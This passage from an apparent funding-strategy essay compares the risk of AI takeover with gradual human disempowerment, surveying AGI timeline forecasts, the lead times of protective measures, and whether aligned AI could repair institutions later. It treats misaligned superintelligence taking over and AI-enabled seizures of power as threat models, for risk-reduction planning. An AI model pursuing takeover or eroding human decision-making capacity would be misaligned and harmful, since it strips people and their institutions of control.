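Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave a handful of estimates, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. In a second model, where work done today attracts more work later, the ratio fell to about 0.66, which made work on the later problem more valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the true ratio was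 somewhere between the two and leaned towards a portfolio of separate efforts.

His argument applies only partly to the two dangers discussed here. If a takeover could come in three years and the worst accumulated harm in fifteen, many more people will have a chance to work on the second. But the tenfold ratio holds only if they do that work. Almost no money now goes to preventing gradual disempowerment, and if a funder waits for others to start, the others may be waiting too.

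### When might powerful AI arrive?

Several prominent forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved earlier in late 2026. In October, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, or by about 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", which is roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. On November 25, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

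Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project now expects even faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI having so large an effect by November, so their forecasts could easily change again.

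In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. He argues that when well-informed experts disagree this much, nobody should be confident in a narrow range. His own median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He also uses a higher threshold, which is AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

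Recent experience gives the shorter forecasts some support. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that most people had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. If longer forecasts were late by the same proportion, the two to three years Hassabis predicts could become as many as nine.

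None of these people was forecasting when a takeover would happen. Lifland and colleagues' upper figure is 65%. If that were the chance that a system strong enough to attempt a takeover arrives before 2028, and one in ten such arrivals ended in a takeover, the resulting risk would be 6.5%. A funder who reads "65% before 2028" as the chance of catastrophe would greatly undervalue protection that arrives later.

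Fast progress would also bring the slow danger closer. Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" disempowerment could take only a few years, and that people could lose any realistic chance of reversing it well before they felt the worst effects. He quotes the researcher known as davidad, who thought economic competition or AI's psychological hold on people could cause an irrecoverable loss of control in one to five years, with extinction still 10 to 20 years away. If that is right, a funder who waits for the takeover danger to pass may miss the period when gradual disempowerment could still be reversed.

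### What can finish in time?

A measure's lead time is the time from the decision to start until it gives protection. The durations in the next table are rough. The table assumes that work starts in December 2026 and that the law takes a year to pass and then 18 months to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act would.

| Measure | Lead time | Ready if powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027? | End of 2029? | 2038? |
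|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups in a hospital | 1 year | Just | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing law | 2.5 years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty with inspections | 5 years | No | No | Yes |
| New research field with trained staff | 10 years | No | No | Yes |

Five years is not especially slow for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965, and it came into force in 1970. The last row resembles Ord's example of AI governance. Allan Dafoe was trying to found that field about ten years ago, and hundreds of people now work in it.

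Short timelines favour quick measures, and some of these protect mainly against accumulating harm rather than a takeover. Hospital backups, for example, could be ready in a year, whereas an enforceable international ban would normally take much longer. Lifland and colleagues allow for this delay by proposing that the industry pause first, which a company can do in days, and that governments then negotiate an agreement. If a pause delayed powerful AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, the licensing law in the table would be ready in time.

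Slow measures can still be worth funding when short timelines look likely. Suppose a one-year programme is certain to finish and removes 0.3 points of risk, while a six-year programme that costs the same removes 1 point if it finishes and nothing otherwise. The six-year programme is the better choice for anyone who thinks it has more than a 30% chance of finishing in time.

Ord recommends giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. But he worries that professionals in the field may already be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, different governments and much higher unemployment, so a plan built around today's companies might be useless. In a 2014 paper on the timing of efforts to reduce existential risk, Ord favoured planning,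 training and growth for the following decade, which has now ended, with more direct work later.

### Can aligned AI repair institutions later?

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets out an argument for working only on alignment now and deferring other problems. If superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and the state of people's institutions won't matter. If it is aligned, it can help people solve their remaining problems. The paper accepts this argument for some tasks but not for most of the important ones.

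Searching for new drugs by hand can wait, because if AI will soon do it far faster, the work people do now matters only until then. Negotiating a treaty takes a long time, and superintelligence might not shorten it much, because governments would still have to consult, bargain and ratify. A funder should ask whether better AI would speed up the slowest step of each measure. It probably would for finding drug candidates, but the slowest step in negotiating a treaty may be getting people to agree.

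Some opportunities also disappear. Forethought gives the example of a deal in which the United States and China agree that whichever reaches superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has a reason to sign. Likewise, a group that seized power using moderately capable AI would control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

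Mowshowitz considers deferral a reasonable fallback and much safer than asking AI to solve alignment, which would require people to rely on a system before they knew they could trust it. But he wouldn't make deferral the main plan, because some steps can't be undone. For example, making AGI generally available could sharply reduce the options left by the time anyone asked for advice.

The case for leaving accumulative risk until aligned AI can help depends on whether people will still be able to act on its advice. Suppose aligned AI could remove 8 points of accumulative risk, but there is only a 50% chance that courts, voters and officials will still have enough power to use its help. The expected benefit is 4 points. Raising that chance to 60% would add 0.8 points, which is more than a programme that repaired 0.5 points of damage today would achieve. So even a funder who expects AI to do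 most of the repair has reason to spend now on keeping that repair possible.

Some of that work is ordinary. Forethought notes that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Changing procurement and security rules and training staff would help governments use better advice when it becomes available.

### Would institutions ever get their turn?

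Putting institutions second assumes that someone will return to them. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that policy myopia, the political tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural harm, makes this less likely. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that choose which information gets attention make the tendency worse. Governments move experts and money from prevention to emergencies, delegate more decisions to AI because people seem slow, and gradually lose the ability to question what the AI recommends.

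The argument rests mainly on a model. Each year, human decision-making capacity C changes according to

next year's C = C × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if people leave the capacity unused)

where D is now the share of decisions delegated to AI. With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. Sahoo took the two rates from research on subjects such as outsourcing and the loss of unused skills. In the main simulation, capacity becomes too low to rebuild after 15 to 20 years, and other plausible rates give anything from 8 to 50.

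The equation never lets capacity rise, so continued delegation must wear it down to this point in every version, whatever the rates. Sahoo treats the agreement among versions as a sign that the result is robust, but it follows from that assumption. The finding that ordinary remedies only delay the loss depends on the same assumption. A government that hired and trained more experts could not recover in this equation, although real governments sometimes do.

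The only historical data are a series on US federal spending, which Sahoo sorted into prevention and crisis response. Adjusted for inflation, prevention spending fell 39%, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes the 2007 figure as about 86% of federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Even an accurate series wouldn't test the claim about AI, because AI had little to do with federal budgets for most of that period.

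Policy myopia is still a plausible worry, but it applies to both dangers. A takeover that hasn't happened is also easy to neglect, and the measures against it are also prevention. The worry is a reason to doubt any promise to fund institutions later, because another emergency will probably be competing for the money by then. Sahoo proposes prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. A foundation could do something similar by setting aside a small fund for institutions now and barring its staff from using it for anything else.

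Delaying work on institutions could also increase the sudden danger, because a ban needs governments that can pass laws, inspect data centres and trust one another's reports. Suppose weakening institutions made the 2% yearly risk of sudden catastrophe grow by a tenth each year. The yearly risk would reach about 4.7% in the tenth year, and the chance of getting through the decade without a sudden catastrophe would fall from 82% to 72%. The real effect is unmeasured, but in this example keeping institutions from weakening would lower the decade's risk by more than nine percentage points. A funder who cared only about takeovers would therefore still have reason to start that work now.
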